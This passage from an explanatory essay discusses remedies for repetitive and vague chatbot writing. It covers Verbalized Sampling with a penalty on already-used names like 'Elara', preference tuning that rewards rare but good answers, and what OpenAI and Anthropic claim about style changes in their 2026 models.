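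But raters could still have caused the sharpening through typicality bias. The ban may also have influenced the models, since every story's prompt contained the same 20 banned names. A list full of soft, fantastical names might lead the models to produce similar ones.

The most successful method in the table builds on Verbalized Sampling. The model first writes the story with blanks in place of names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A separate program chooses a set and fills in the blanks. This method alone reduced matches by 89%. Using blanks without the five proposals reduced matches much less, and "Elara" remained the top name in 8 of the 19 models.

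The program can also keep a count of the names it has used. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability the model gave to set $i$, and $s_i$ is a score for how common its names already are, the program chooses that set with a probability proportional to

$$\hat p_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

A larger $\lambda$ penalises common names more. With $\lambda$ at zero, the count has no effect, and "Elara" remained the most common name for one Qwen model throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of all characters. The name soon almost disappeared once the count took effect. A stricter rule, which rejects any set containing a name above a fixed limit, brought the total reduction to 95%.

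Verbalized Sampling gives one person a choice of names, but across many users the same favourite will still appear too often. Giving the system a memory removes most of the remaining repetition. This supports the earlier point that a chatbot repeats itself partly because it has no record of its answers to other people, but it doesn't show why the favourite was Elara.

The benefit to readers is uncertain. Three people, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the strict method's names to those of ordinary stories in 6 of the 8 pairs on which they reached a decision, which could easily be chance. The method also used 3.3 times as many tokens, and the stories themselves stayed alike. Among 15 models, near-duplicate stories were more common without the pictures (71%) than with them (38%), whatever the characters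 were called. The five pictures added detail to the request, which evidently did more to vary the plots than new names did.

### Rewarding rare answers that are good enough

Preference tuning could instead reward variety from the start. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) reviews several such methods. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps answers that are good and rare. CRPO adds rewards for novelty and surprise to the usual reward for usefulness, and Spectrum Tuning trains a model on many different valid answers.

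Suppose a model writes ten metaphors for time. Six compare it to a river and score 0.90 for quality, three compare it to a thief and score 0.88, and one compares it to a slow leak and scores 0.84. Ordinary preference tuning would treat the river as the best answer. A method that selects the rarest answer scoring at least 0.80 would select the leak, which scores 0.06 lower than the river. If the minimum were 0.86, it would select the thief, which scores only 0.02 lower. The minimum therefore limits how much quality the developer trades for variety.

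Song describes what each method rewards but doesn't compare their drawbacks, which can be severe. The first version of Xiao and colleagues' bonus for variety made a small model's text unreadable. Researchers who measure gains in variety also need to check the length of the texts. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Deshpande and others showing that common measures of diversity favour short texts, so a model could seem more varied just because it wrote less.

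If such training widens a model's answers without much loss of quality, then preference tuning doesn't have to make a model repetitive, but it would be harder to say what made the original model repetitive. Rewarding rare metaphors offsets a rater's preference for river metaphors, but it also offsets an optimiser's tendency to magnify chance errors, and it could broaden a model that supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed. A more revealing experiment would change the ratings and the optimiser separately and start each run from the same model.

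### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had worked on the style of new models. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI addressed stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and showed the changes in side-by-side answers. Anthropic responded to complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon in Claude Opus 5.5, and said that answers now give the main point earlier.

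These are developers' claims about their own products. Wu and colleagues describe OpenAI's material as goals and selected demonstrations, which can't show how often a stock phrase appears in ordinary use. They found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

The best independent evidence is Clark and colleagues' comparison of Opus 5.5 with Opus 5, which agrees with Anthropic's claim about phrasing but didn't cover whether the main point came earlier. Wu and colleagues cite a *Tom's Guide* writer who found Opus 5.5's editing less formulaic, and two social media posts that praised its writing, but neither post included a full prompt and answer. Wu and colleagues cite no independent measurement of style for Sol or Luna.

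Even a confirmed improvement wouldn't show what caused it, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports large gains in coding and a 40% lower running cost than Opus 5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the two models are faster and more affordable than GPT-6 Astra and were trained with similar methods. An outside researcher can't tell whether clearer phrasing came from new example answers, different ratings, hidden instructions or something else. The companies could find out by training two versions that differ in only one of these.

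### Whether any remedy also reduces vagueness

Most of these studies measured only repetition, and a remedy for repetition can easily leave the writing just as vague. A chatbot barred from writing "many factors" can write "a range of considerations" instead, and changing a character's name from Elara to Nadia doesn't make her more vivid. Paech and colleagues did test knowledge and arithmetic after training with FTPO and found little change, but a model that answers test questions correctly can still leave those facts out of its prose.

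Verbalized Sampling has a better chance of helping. Suppose the gardener with the tall, pale seedlings asked for five possible causes and the probability of each. A useful reply might put too little light at 70%, too much warmth at 15% and crowding at 10%, followed by two rarer causes. Such a list is hard to write without naming something specific, and the gardener could check each cause in turn. But the model could also list five broad headings, such as "environmental conditions" and "care routine". Zhang and colleagues report that the method produces a wider range of answers to factual questions with several correct answers, with no loss of accuracy. That is encouraging, but those questions already ask for specific answers.

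Adding detail to a request seems to make replies less vague without stopping them from repeating one another. In Mikah Sargent's small test, which used text messages about a cancelled dinner, the replies became specific, but some were still identical. This suggests that vagueness and repetition have at least partly different causes, though a handful of messages can't establish that.

The developers' changes could affect both repetition and vagueness. Stock terms are a form of repetition, and removing low-value detail leaves more room for detail that matters. But cutting detail could also make an answer vaguer, if the model drops a specific fact about light and keeps a general sentence about patience and care. Side-by-side examples chosen by the developers wouldn't show how often that happens.

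An older remedy, Li and colleagues' penalty for generic replies, targeted both repetition and vagueness. It penalized "I don't know" both because that reply was common and because it fitted almost anything. The same idea could guide preference tuning today. A developer could reward an answer to a question about seedlings for being much more probable after that question than after one about house plants or lawns. "Many factors can affect how a young plant develops" would get almost no reward, while "Move the lamp closer" would get a good deal more. The developer would need to check accuracy separately, since a made-up fact about seedlings would score just as well as a true one.
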